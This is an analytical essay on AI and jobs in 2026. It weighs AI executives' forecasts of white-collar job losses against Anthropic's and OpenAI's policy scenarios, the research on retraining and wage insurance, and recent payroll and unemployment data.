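Suppose a task takes a person an hour and AI a thousandth of that, or 3.6 seconds. If the AI needs more than 3.6 seconds to explain the task to the person, it would be faster to do the task itself. Even if explaining took no time, an employer would pay the person no more than the price of 3.6 seconds of AI time. For the person to earn $20 for the hour, an hour of AI time would have to cost at least $20,000.

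Noah Smith argues that scarce computing power could protect well-paid human work. For that to happen in this example, prices would have to be that high, and the better AI is at ordinary tasks, the higher they would have to be. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) cites economic scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse.

A stronger reason to expect some paid work to remain is that customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Audiences still watch human chess champions, though computers beat them long ago, and a society might insist on human judges however good the software became. Cheaper AI does not remove this demand unless tastes or laws change. But chess supports few professionals, and nobody knows how many other jobs would survive for the same reason.

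Amodei ends his discussion of jobs with five remedies: better data, encouraging companies to do more with the same staff, moving employees to new roles within a company, philanthropy, and progressive taxation. He describes them all as ways to buy time. He does not propose a public retraining programme, which is consistent with his argument that retraining may fail.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

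In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026, Amodei called enduring job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and wrote that there was a decent possibility of it despite everyone's efforts. He again included training among his remedies, suggesting training grants, better job matching, wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought long-term income support such as universal basic income would probably be necessary, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

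Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework with the essay. It ties proposals for the US government to three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, job matching, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
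| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, subsidised retraining and other help for the worst-hit industries, payments for people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly universal basic income or public funds that own shares in AI companies, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

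The US unemployment rate was 4.3% at the time (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). Anthropic considers the measures in the top row sensible in almost any scenario, so they do not have to wait for the rate to reach 5%. The token tax that Amodei suggested in 2025 would now belong in the bottom row, which includes a levy on AI use among several possible taxes that Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate.

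The unemployment rate is an awkward trigger for a policy meant to deal with Amodei's forecast, because half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without pushing the rate to the 10% that triggers the stronger measures. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but it sets no thresholds for them.

Wage insurance is the easiest of the proposals to test, because the United States has already tried it for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, give the example of someone who earned $50,000 a year and finds a new job at $40,000. The government pays half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years, so the worker has $45,000 a year before tax during that time. The total of $10,000 is also the most anyone could receive under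 the usual rules. Someone whose pay fell from $70,000 to $40,000 would qualify for $15,000 a year and reach the limit after eight months.

Amodei describes a more generous version that pays the whole difference. The worker in the example would get $10,000 a year, but would gain nothing by choosing a $45,000 job over a $40,000 one while the payments lasted. Neither version helps graduates who never get a first job, because they have no old salary to insure. These graduates, who are at the centre of his forecast, would have to rely on other measures, such as the payments for people who cannot find a first job, which Anthropic reserves for when unemployment reaches 10%.

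Anthropic concedes that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium". If that happened and disruption reached the level of the 10% scenario, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" within firms. It wants the same rules for every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

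This is a notable position for a company that sells AI to employers, but it has little effect on Anthropic today because the condition is a long way off and Anthropic doesn't say what the regulations would require. It is also unclear how a government would know in time whether it faced a temporary shock or a lasting fall in demand for labour. This matters because Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

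Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as Amodei's essay, lists $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for fellowships. Helping displaced workers directly costs far more. Based on figures from Hyman and colleagues, the US trade programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, mostly on training and extended unemployment benefits. At that rate, helping the 9.8 million extra unemployed people in the 10% case would cost about $264 billion.

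### What the studies of retraining found

Anthropic calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed and cites an experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act, a 1982 law that funded training for poor Americans. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) analysed the experiment, which covered about 21,000 people at 16 local sites. Researchers randomly chose which applicants could enrol and barred the rest for 18 months. The training typically lasted three to four months and cost about $2,400 a person.

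Congress's audit office, the GAO, later used social security records to check whether the benefits lasted. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996) shows that men in the training group earned roughly $300 to $500 a year more than men in the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first three years. Women gained about $300 to $600 a year, with significant differences for four years. People aged 16 to 21 had no significant gain in any year, and by the fifth year no group did. The training may still have been helping, since women in the training group earned about $6,600 in the fifth year, against $6,200 in the control group. Some people in the training group never enrolled, and some in the control group found training elsewhere, so the experiment probably understates the benefit to those who took the courses. But even $400 a year is a small gain for someone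 who has lost a career.

Anthropic also cites a 2018 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Its working-paper version, *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), compared 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job-search help and subsidised employment, about half of them from German-speaking and Nordic countries. Programmes typically raised the share of participants in work by one to three percentage points in the first year afterwards, three to five points in the second year, and five to twelve points after that. The effects of training were among those that grew most over time.

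A gain of ten percentage points is about as large as the employment gap between American men with a two-year college degree and those who stopped at high school. Still, it means only ten more people in every hundred have jobs. Card and colleagues found smaller average effects for older workers, the group Altman had worried about, and for young people, whom Amodei's forecast concerned.

Anthropic is more hopeful about short courses designed for particular employers and industries. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examined WorkAdvance, in which four organisations in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio trained low-income adults for fields such as computing, health care and manufacturing. More than 2,500 applicants entered a lottery for places between 2011 and 2013. Winners earned 14% more than the other applicants in the second year and about 12%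 more in the seventh.

The average covers large differences between organisations. Per Scholas, which taught computing skills in New York, raised earnings by 26% in the second year, while another New York organisation had little effect. The organisations also screened applicants before the lottery with interviews and tests of reading and mathematics, so the results apply to motivated people with reasonable basic skills. Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs, and the effect on employment had faded by the fifth or sixth year. WorkAdvance is therefore better evidence that training can improve people's jobs than that it can prevent long-term unemployment. Its most successful courses also led to computing jobs, which may be poor jobs to train for if Amodei is right about AI.

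The evidence for wage insurance is stronger, at least in the United States. Using data on 76,500 workers, Hyman and colleagues compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after, when they became eligible. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so they adjusted for the same age gap among workers whose employers' layoffs did not qualify for the trade programme. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. People just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the four years, and eligibility added more than $18,000 to that. The extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost to the government.

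The scheme worked mainly by getting people back to work about three months sooner. Amodei hopes that wage insurance will encourage people to start training for "a new career ladder", but Hyman and colleagues found that eligible workers were no more likely to change industry and that their pay did not grow faster. Trials in Canada and Germany produced weaker results, perhaps because their rules were stricter. Canadian workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and German workers had to apply for the benefit before starting the new job.

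### When everyone needs a new job at once

All these studies compare people who got help with similar people who did not. This can overstate the benefit to the economy if the two groups compete for the same jobs. For example, 200 equally qualified people might apply for 120 jobs. Without training, 60 from each half of the group would be hired. If one half takes a course and employers prefer them, perhaps 66 trained and 54 untrained people would get jobs. An experiment would show a gain of 12 percentage points, but the number of people in work would still be 120.

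Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment in which help for young job-seekers came largely at the expense of other applicants where unemployment was high, but not where employers were short of workers. They argue that training people for growing industries should harm other applicants less, because it can fill vacancies and raise output. But growing industries are harder to find if AI disrupts many similar occupations at once.

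Wage insurance has a similar limit, because it makes a lower-paid job more attractive but doesn't create one. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the US scheme, and employers didn't know which applicants were eligible. If every displaced worker qualified, employers could offer lower wages and leave the government to make up part of the difference. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates don't cover such effects.

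Retraining can still help when unemployment is high. Card and colleagues found that programmes tended to have larger effects in recessions, especially short ones. People who train during a short recession can be ready when employers start hiring again. But if AI permanently reduces demand for their work, hiring may never recover.

Retraining is more promising where employers struggle to fill jobs. Anthropic mentions shortages in health care and teaching, and proposes more public spending on such work if unemployment passes its historical peaks. This spending would create jobs as well as candidates for them. A paralegal who retrained as a nurse would then not take a job from anyone else, provided taxpayers were willing to fund the job.

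## 2026: what the five now say, and what the employment data show

In January 2026 Hassabis, Huang and Nadella all spoke about work at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Hassabis's view was the closest to Amodei's. In a session with Amodei on 20 January, he said AI might begin to affect junior jobs and internships that year, and he thought hiring for them was perhaps already slowing. In June 2025 he had spoken about disruption only in general terms. He still expected new and more meaningful jobs over the next five years or so, but he considered the period after AI matches human abilities uncharted territory.

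He advised undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools and suggested that this could do more for them than a traditional internship. They might well learn more that way, but an internship also gives an employer time to judge them and can lead to a job offer.

Huang's advice had barely changed since 2025. On 21 January he told Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, that building data centres would need plumbers, electricians and steelworkers, and that their pay was rising. He also distinguished the tasks in a job from its purpose. He argued that radiologists now use AI to read scans, yet hospitals employ more of them because they can treat more patients. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, but radiologists, unlike junior analysts, are well protected by medical licensing.

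Nadella, who spoke to Fink on 20 January, was most concerned with diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and industries. He warned that the public would stop tolerating the industry's use of scarce energy unless AI improved things like health, education and business productivity. He wanted workers to learn AI skills that make them better at providing a product or service. This advice is more specific than his 2025 memo about "unlearning", but it leaves open how many junior staff employers will want.

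### Altman: fewer losses than he expected

Altman became more optimistic. On 26 May 2026, speaking by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about, though he said it might still happen.

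In June 2025 he said he did not believe Amodei's forecast, but he evidently expected substantial job losses even then, though smaller or slower than Amodei predicted.

Altman's explanation was that many jobs have a "human part". He had let AI answer his messages, labelled as coming from "Sam's AI", but went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person. This is weak evidence about entry-level work, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him, while few clients care who built the spreadsheet behind a bank's presentation.

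OpenAI had made a more careful version of the argument in April. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to the work, and whether demand will grow enough to keep the same number of people employed if AI makes the service cheaper.

| Group | Share of jobs | Examples | Why |
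|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | AI can do much of the work, and demand may not grow enough |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, software developers | People remain necessary, but each can do more |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers | Lower prices could attract many more customers |
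| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | The main tasks are physical |

The full report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), explains that OpenAI answered the question about demand by having its model GPT-5.4 estimate how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Suppose AI also cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%. If customers buy 8% more, total work falls by about 3%, because 1.08 × 0.9 is about 0.97. If they buy 15% more, it rises by about 3.5%. The sorting therefore depends heavily on these estimates, which OpenAI calls rough.

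OpenAI says the groups are not forecasts of job losses. But "reorganise" is a mild word for the second group, since Richmond writes that these jobs "may see declining employment". This group and the high-risk group together make up 42% of jobs, or about 62 million.

### Altman on working hours and careers

In July, on the *Relentless* podcast, Altman said society never gets the promised "four-hour work week" and that he didn't expect AI to change that. He thought people would be much busier than they had expected, would complain about it and secretly be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, took this to mean that AI would never shorten the working week. That goes further than the quotation, which doesn't rule out a four-day week. Tangermann argues more convincingly that employers are already using AI to make people work harder and that those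 who survive layoffs often take on their former colleagues' duties, which makes being busy a poor measure of whether workers have benefited.

In October Altman told Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. He advised students to try something new, such as starting a business. He expressed "chronic disappointment" with MBA students who wanted to do what "was cool five years ago", but the headline of Fore (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*, applied the phrase to all of Gen Z.

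The advice suits Stanford MBA students, who can usually find a good job if their company fails. It is riskier for a graduate with debts and no savings, and it offers little to the older workers he had worried about in 2025. Fore notes that Americans filed a record 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, but an application doesn't show that the business earned its founder a living.

### Did Amodei change his mind?

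Amodei seemed to move towards Altman's view on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and people become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative.

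Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person takes as long as before to do the rest, the job goes ten times as fast. If AI is only ten times faster at its 90%, the job takes 19% of the original time (10% for the person and 9% for the AI), so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. The firm still needs the person because of Amdahl's law, and it might keep as many people as before because of the Jevons paradox.

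Amodei had used the same 90% example in October 2024, in the essay that also predicted the argument would eventually stop working. He qualified it in New York too, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining the economy could cause "this big disruption". A new balance that takes years to arrive would do little for people who lose their jobs early on.

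He repeated the warning about enduring job loss in his June essay, so in May he had changed his emphasis for one audience but had not changed his forecast.

He and Dimon also supported government-funded retraining. Dimon mentioned US help for workers displaced by the North American Free Trade Agreement, then conceded that it had worked badly because the benefits were too hard to get.

Amodei continued to warn about jobs in the autumn. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported him as saying that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years. If he meant five years from then, his deadline has moved from May 2030 to November 2031. In early December he said that employment risks might affect how quickly the United States deploys AI, but he opposed a unilateral pause by the American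 industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. Both are brief second-hand reports, so they are weak evidence of any change in his forecast.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September Anthropic's economists published a model of the US economy that allows a better test of Amodei's figures (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). They assume that AI automates a growing share of mental work and that displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. Anton Korinek, who disputed Huang's optimism in 2025, now works at Anthropic.

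The table combines figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The last row is total output multiplied by the workers' share.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Extra output compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
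| Unemployment | Little effect | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of output | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% unemployment, and only the lower end. That scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and firms would have to adopt the AI quickly. Some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the model shows what a forecast like Amodei's would require but not how likely it is.

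As the last row shows, the economy produces about 30% more in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but workers as a group earn slightly less. Pay for knowledge workers falls by more than 10%, while other workers earn much more. Altman's 2021 fund and Amodei's proposed taxes were meant to address this situation.

The model also leaves out highly capable robots, so coders and call-centre staff in it can become electricians or nurses without facing new competition from machines. If Amodei is right that physical work will probably not protect people for long, the model makes adaptation look too easy. It leaves out government responses and recessions, and it doesn't follow individual workers. Reviewers pointed out that it therefore gives only a coarse picture of what people lose when they are displaced.

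In August Anthropic also surveyed more than 10,000 Americans about what they expected from AI. The typical answers implied unemployment of around 5% in 2030, and about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

### What has happened to employment

Peter McCrory, Amodei's head of economics at Anthropic, sees no sign of mass displacement so far. In July 2026 he published an essay on X drawing on 18 months of the company's research. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with jobs was near its highest level in decades. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as not expecting AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now".

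McCrory also found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. An earlier Anthropic study had described a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" as unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, which the researchers' method would clearly detect. Fortune (2026) reported that this had not happened by March.

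He attributes this to AI's abilities still being uneven. There is no occupation on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise get better results from it. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), he also found that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers were not changing occupations any faster than before. But he noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened, which might also reflect higher interest rates, remote work or the slowdown after the pandemic.

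*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about young people. The three Stanford economists use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, measured mainly by an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

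Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Out of every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. By the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. (Their earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% used a different method.)

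Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows large declines among young software developers and growth among older ones. OpenAI's framework puts all software developers in one group, so it can't show this split.

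Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home leaves 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

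The education adjustment is hard to interpret. Graduates may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI is also especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

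The 19% gap is also far short of Amodei's forecast of half. It widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. The comparison is rough, because the payroll study covers young people in exposed occupations, not entry-level office jobs, and Amodei expects the losses to speed up.

### Why unemployment can stay low

Employers can shrink their junior staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees and 25 of them leave or move up each year. If it hires 15 replacements instead of 25, it has ten fewer junior employees after a year. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms are hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, while those already in such jobs have not become more likely to leave.

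Young workers in the most exposed occupations are also a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is roughly 4.2% of all workers. If employment among these young workers had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be only about 0.9% higher. Even if everyone who would have held those additional jobs were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a percentage point.

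The official rate would also leave out those who took other work or went back to college. McCrory's comparison can miss new graduates too, because government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so don't count a graduate who has never worked as an unemployed analyst.

October's national rate of 4.1% is therefore good evidence against mass displacement so far, but it is little help in judging how hard it is to find a first office job.

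### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

Critics have accused Amodei of advertising his product, and they could suspect Altman of a commercial motive too. Claims Journal noted that Altman's reassurance came as OpenAI was preparing to file for a share sale that could value it at $1 trillion. When Amodei sounded more hopeful in May, Lichtenberg suggested that either Amodei had seen new evidence or his earlier language had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

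In his May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei answered the charge of hype by asking sceptics to consider what would follow if the warnings were right. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely. In September 2026 he accused the industry of the opposite fault, saying that "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic says in its June policy framework that it is "not seeking job displacement" and is working to prevent or minimise it, but what its customers do with the product matters more here than its intentions.

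A commercial motive is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's intuition, such as Altman's story about his messages. But it doesn't show whether a forecast is true. Critics could find a motive behind almost any statement, since warnings about jobs can help sell software and investors may buy shares when they are reassured. They could find one for McCrory too. He contradicted the tone of his chief executive's warnings, which counts in his favour, but a healthy labour market is also convenient for a company that sells automation.

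Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. Anyone can look up the unemployment figures McCrory cites, but only Anthropic holds the full records of how people use Claude. Amodei's original forecast had numbers and a deadline, so outsiders can check whether it came true, whatever his motives were. Altman cited no job figures in Sydney and did not say how many losses would amount to an apocalypse.
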